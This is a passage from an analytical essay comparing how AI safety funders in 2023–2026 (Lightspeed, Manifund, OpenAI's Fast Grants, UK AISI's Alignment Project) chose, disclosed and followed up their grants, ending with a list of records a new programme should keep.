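A committee that needed a majority would almost never make that mistake. Supporters of committees have in mind grants like Epoch's confidential benchmark, which a single regrantor funded and Richardson thought might speed up dangerous capabilities.

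The same calculation can support regranting. If a project is odd but excellent, and each person has a 5 per cent chance of seeing its merit, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of sixteen independent regrantors will fund it, while the committee almost never would. Which system does better depends on whether the pool contains more projects whose harm is hard to see or more whose merit is. For a $7,200 stipend to study AI consciousness, the possible harm is small and the case for letting one person decide is strong. For a project that could make AI more capable or spread dangerous biological knowledge, a second opinion is worth a few weeks' delay.

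The committee in this argument is also better staffed than any that existed in 2023. Most managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had other jobs, and its chair was about to leave. Linch guessed that Open Philanthropy had only one or two people who could approve grants for alignment research. Hiring more specialists would have taken time, and Manifund had asked many of the obvious candidates to be regrantors.

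Paying grantmakers a salary doesn't guarantee that they spend money well either. The US National Science Foundation let its programme officers make small, quick grants without the usual outside review, and about one in ten led to transformative results, according to the Good Science Project. The officers still used the scheme less than they could have. When the foundation replaced it in 2009, its director urged them to spend up to 5 per cent of their budgets on the new versions, but they spent less than 3 per cent even in 2020, when they had a pandemic to respond to. These officers were full-time professionals, so busy volunteers aren't the only grantmakers who leave budgets unused.

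In practice, the two systems differed less than their names suggest. Individual managers evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, often using the same kind of personal judgement as regrantors. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research even though he strongly disagreed with its direction, because Turner's work had repeatedly turned out better than he expected. He also backed Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment with $100,000. He hadn't found anyone who could explain the work to him simply, so he relied mainly on references and her contributions to other discussions. A regrantor could have made either grant for the same reasons. Although the fund had an open application form and a common bar, while Manifund applicants could get approval from a named person within days, decisions in both systems often depended on one person's opinion of the applicant.

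## What each funder made public about its grants

An outsider can follow many of Manifund's 2023 grants from the first proposal to the recipient's report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published Lightspeed's grants in a single table. The closest thing to a public list of the Superalignment Fast Grants is 14 entries in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)*, the nonprofit's tax return.

| Item | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regranting | Superalignment Fast Grants |
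|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Organisations by name, most individuals by surname | Named, with a page for each project | Institutions only, for 14 entries |
| Amount | Recommendations, not payments | Awards and withdrawals | For the same 14 entries |
| Purpose | A few words at most | The recipient's proposal | The same three words in every entry |
| Reasons for the grant | None | Usually a comment from the regrantor | None |
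| Progress reports | None | On some project pages | Emails to OpenAI, not public |
| Final results | None | Closing reports from some recipients | No collection; recipients publish their own |
| Rejected applications | Totals only, from Habryka | Open-call proposals, but no record of private refusals | None from OpenAI; a university reported 2,700 proposals |

Without recipients' full names, readers can identify mostly those who thanked the funder in print, so the known results probably make Lightspeed and OpenAI look better than a full list would.

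If a funder doesn't publish a grant's purpose, readers can't tell whether the recipient changed plans. Joseph Bloom's proposal is on Manifund's site, so readers can compare it with his later work. He says Lightspeed also funded him, but Lightspeed published no plan.

Reasons written down before the results are known help separate skill from luck. If a regrantor backs someone for a mathematical idea and that person succeeds at something else, the regrantor chose a good person but misjudged the idea. Even Manifund's record of these reasons is incomplete. Its ledger shows 25 contributions by regrantors to the eight largest projects of its 2025 cycle and quotes a reason for 19 of them. The other six total about $65,000 out of $1.1 million.

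None of the three funders has published enough about rejected applications for anyone to compare recipients with similar people who got no money. Total numbers of applications and acceptances still show how selective a fund was, and the Long-Term Future Fund routinely reports them. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 159 acceptances among 825 applications, or 19.3 per cent.

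### What publication costs

Lightspeed's organisers had meant to be more open. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), Habryka complained that donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had little insight into its grants, especially now that it was writing up fewer of them. He also warned applicants that evaluations might become public, and the application form had a separate field for confidential information. But Lightspeed didn't publish the evaluations, apparently because other work came first.

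Manifund would like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. For the 13 regrantors of 2025, that minimum comes to 780 hours a year, which would cost about $47,000 at the $60 an hour used earlier for Becker's time. That is 2.3 per cent of the $2 million they gave away. Publication alone would cost less, because writing takes up only part of those hours.

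Of the 141 people and projects that the Long-Term Future Fund paid in the eleven months to March 2024, 25 asked for anonymity in its public reports, according to Zhang and colleagues. Those 25 received $790,251, about 15 per cent of the money. The fund kept their grants in its table without names, so readers could still see how much it had paid. In the previous sixteen months, according to Bergal, 52 of 327 grantees asked for no public report at all. Roughly one recipient in six therefore wanted some privacy, which is a good reason to offer anonymity but a poor reason to publish nothing about the rest.

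Applicants need more protection than recipients, because a list of applicants also reveals who was rejected. Lightspeed nearly exposed its list by accident because its application software let applicants see who else had been given access. Habryka had to switch to approving each request by hand.

The remaining drawback is that funders may avoid a good but odd grant because it would embarrass them. Manifund believes this happens to larger funders, and said that Open Philanthropy sometimes sees an opportunity but can't take it because of the risk to its reputation. Manifund also gave a budget to Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at the philanthropic adviser Longview, partly so that he could back projects Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

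Publicity doesn't seem to rule out odd choices at Manifund. Its regrantors have openly paid for an AI safety musical and for research on "acausal" interactions, in which agents that can't communicate take account of each other's reasoning. But Manifund's ledger can't show how many grants regrantors were too embarrassed to make. Publicity may also lead regrantors to write less about the grants most likely to draw criticism, which may explain why the public account of the Epoch AI grant is sparse.

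Publication also benefits recipients. Manifund thinks that early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the Fund's grant wasn't an independent endorsement.

### Lightspeed did not run again

Funders know things about their programmes that they never publish, so their later actions are some evidence of what they thought of them. When Lightspeed launched, Habryka expected further rounds and planned a separate programme of early grants for the next one, but no second round took place.

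Habryka's explanation was mostly about money for running costs. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka wrote that this didn't combine well with distributing millions of dollars. He was still interested in reviving the programme but doubted that Lightcone could sustain it.

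None of this means the grants were bad. Habryka thought he needed $500,000 a year, which is about 5 per cent of what the 2023 round distributed, and Manifund asks its donors for the same share. Lightcone seems to have thought the allocation system worth keeping, since the software is now the basis of Lightcone Commons. But no donor thought a small stand-alone programme justified the overhead.

### Manifund kept going

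Manifund has run its programme every year since 2023. By mid-2026, its public ledger listed 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects, recommended by 22 regrantors. The 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, accounted for 146 of those grants, worth $2.0 million.

After the first year, Manifund looked for regrantors who had time to find projects, and mostly avoided people who already made grants elsewhere. Readers can check the results in the ledger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made 22 grants worth about $450,000. Joel Becker, who had about $50,000 to give in 2023, gave about $350,000. But three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 don't appear in that cycle's list of grants. They may have withdrawn before they received a budget.

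The money was also less concentrated in 2025, when the five largest projects received 43 per cent of it, against 63 per cent in 2023. Some still went to projects that regrantors had no special advantage in funding. Manifund had asked for grants that were "local, small & fast", yet the largest total, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Another $135,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the regrantors who funded Lightcone, wrote that it was "not in the category of things I wanted to fund" from his budget, which he had intended for individuals studying scheming.

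In arguing to continue the programme in 2026, Manifund said that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed. It argued that giving more people budgets is also easier than hiring and managing full-time staff while the field is growing fast. Manifund also said that the programme trains its regrantors. Becker, for instance, later joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

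The first argument is plausible for a grant like Becker's $7,200 to Rob Long. It is less plausible for Forethought, because five regrantors who pick the same organisation can't all be acting on private knowledge. Becker also felt that his returns fell after the first $10,000, which suggests the advantage may run out well before $100,000.

Manifund was seeking $2 million to $5 million. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, and use the remaining $1 million to top up the budgets of those who did well. It also wanted employees of AI labs, many of whom can now sell shares, to pay for part of their own budgets.

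Manifund takes a share of donations for its running costs, so it has a reason to continue regranting whatever it thinks of the results. The donors' funding is better evidence of how the grants turned out. They provided $2.25 million for 2025, somewhat more than the two regranting pools of 2023 combined. They presumably read the public record first, though much of that record was Manifund's account of its own successes.

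### OpenAI handed the choice to others

OpenAI continued to fund outside alignment research but stopped selecting the projects itself. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, an international fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would let the fund support more already vetted projects, without creating a new programme or selection process. OpenAI wanted outsiders to explore ideas that would matter even if today's dominant methods stop working.

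Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, but no access to its internal systems. They can work in Berkeley alongside other researchers. Each must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

The fellowship is more closely supervised than the one OpenAI offered graduate students in 2023, and applicants wait longer for an answer. OpenAI promised to reply by 25 July, 83 days after applications closed on 3 May, compared with four weeks for the Fast Grants.

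According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that it had dissolved its superalignment team. OpenAI must have started arranging the five-month programme with its partner organisation before that report appeared, although the timing invites suspicion.

Neither announcement mentions the Fast Grants or their results. OpenAI may have made its later choices because it was disappointed in the 2023 programme, but the simpler explanation, that the people who ran it had left, fits equally well. The Alignment Project gave OpenAI a way to fund research without replacing them.

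OpenAI's reporting rules have also changed, at least for one programme. In 2023 it expected recipients to make their results public. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes $5 million in grants whose recipients must send the company an interim update and a structured final report, but OpenAI only "strongly" encourages them to publish. It will learn more about these grants than outsiders will, although the research concerns the effects of products like its own. The money comes from OpenAI's company rather than its nonprofit, so the nonprofit's tax return won't list the recipients either.

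### The Alignment Project's fuller record

The Alignment Project had staff to handle disclosure and published detailed figures on its grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and it published a full list of awardees. Readers can calculate from these figures that about one in eight applications reached the shortlist and about three in five of those were funded, but no one can calculate the same rates for OpenAI's programme.

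The selection took more work than any of the 2023 programmes required. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the steps:

1. Applicants describe the problem, the planned outputs and the budget in a short first form.
2. Reviewers score it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.
3. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the project.
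4. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the result.

The separation in the last step addresses the problem Manifund had with Pan and Li's grant, where the project's adviser also recommended it. The protection is incomplete because the guidance also lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria.

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI planned to decide by 19 November. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, more than five months after applications closed, though applicants may have heard earlier.

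The terms also suit institutions better than individuals. Applicants must belong to a university, a nonprofit or a company, and UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving a report on agreed milestones. These reports give the funder a steady record of progress. But someone living on a stipend would have to work for a month before being paid, and an independent researcher would first have to find an organisation to apply through.

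The Alignment Project was carefully administered but did not secure a second round. The UK government had promised one for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

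Each project must end with an evaluation report to the funder, but the guidance includes no commitment to publish it. The 41 shortlisted proposals that UK AISI didn't fund would make an excellent comparison group if someone followed them up, since the applicants had the same help and faced the same panel as those who were funded.

### What a new programme should record from the first day

Most of what was missing from the 2023 records would have been cheap to collect at the time and is now difficult or impossible to recover. A programme that wants others to be able to check its results after three years should keep:

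- **Each recipient's full name, with permission to publish it or a request for anonymity.** Lightspeed's table identifies most individuals by surname alone.
- **The amount recommended, the amount paid and the date of each payment, as separate entries.** Lightspeed's table doesn't show what anyone was paid.
- **The original plan, the sum requested and any later change the funder agreed to.** Lightspeed published none of these.
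- **The reasons for the grant and any ties to the recipient, written before payment.** OpenAI published no reasons, and Manifund's comment approving Pan and Li's grant left out Hendrycks's conflict of interest.
- **What the applicant will do if refused, and who else has the application.** Hoogland gave his account of what Manifund's money changed only after the event.
- **The dates of the application, the decision and the payment.** Neither Manifund nor OpenAI seems to have published typical waiting times for these grants.
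- **Scores for applicants who narrowly missed out, kept private, with consent to contact them later.** No one seems to have followed up Lightspeed's rejected applicants.
- **A final report on every grant, including failures, and a standard wording for acknowledgements.** EleutherAI's post on its 2024 experiments has no funding credit, so their link to OpenAI's grant is a guess.
- **A named person outside the grant team who will keep these records.** OpenAI dissolved the team behind the Fast Grants within months of launching them.
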